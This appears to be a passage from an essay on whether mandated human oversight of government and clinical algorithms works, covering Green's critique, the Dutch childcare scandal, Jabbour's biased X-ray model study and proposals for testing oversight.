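The biased models that Jabbour and colleagues tested would not qualify anyway, because they analysed X-rays. But the result shows a weakness in the idea behind the condition, because clinicians still followed the biased models when heat maps revealed part of the basis of each prediction. The maze studies suggest that a better test is whether the displayed basis lets a clinician check the recommendation with much less effort than working it out from scratch.

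### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise algorithms in government and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. The policies may then legitimise a flawed tool, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. They also shift blame from the agency and developer to the front-line worker. TechDispatch cites a related idea from Madeleine Elish, who calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they could hardly control.

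In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, staff reviewed applications without knowing why the model had selected them. In an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, human review failed to remove a hiring system's bias. A rule that only required a human to make the decision would have allowed both systems.

TechDispatch recommends that agencies give staff the relevant information, enough time and real authority to disagree with a model. In the Colorado child protection trial, social workers had information that the model did not use, and they seem to have made better choices with the model's score than without it. The Parliament Magazine article, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, goes further by calling for randomised trials of human oversight for each high-risk use. It also says agencies should not deploy a system whose biases oversight can't prevent.

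Green would accept much of this. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public be able to review and reject its case. The remaining disagreement is largely about what to do until that evidence exists. Green would have the agency wait, while a defender of the tool could answer that existing decisions also contain errors and nobody has tested those either. That answer is stronger if the tool has already outperformed the existing process in a fair comparison than if the agency bought it because of its AUC.

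Researchers can test oversight without affecting anyone by showing staff a mix of right and wrong advice on past cases. But the tests have to be large. Even with 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues could only narrow the benefit of heat maps to a range of about 10 percentage points. A law requiring such tests would also have to specify how many errors staff must catch and how much good advice they may reject.
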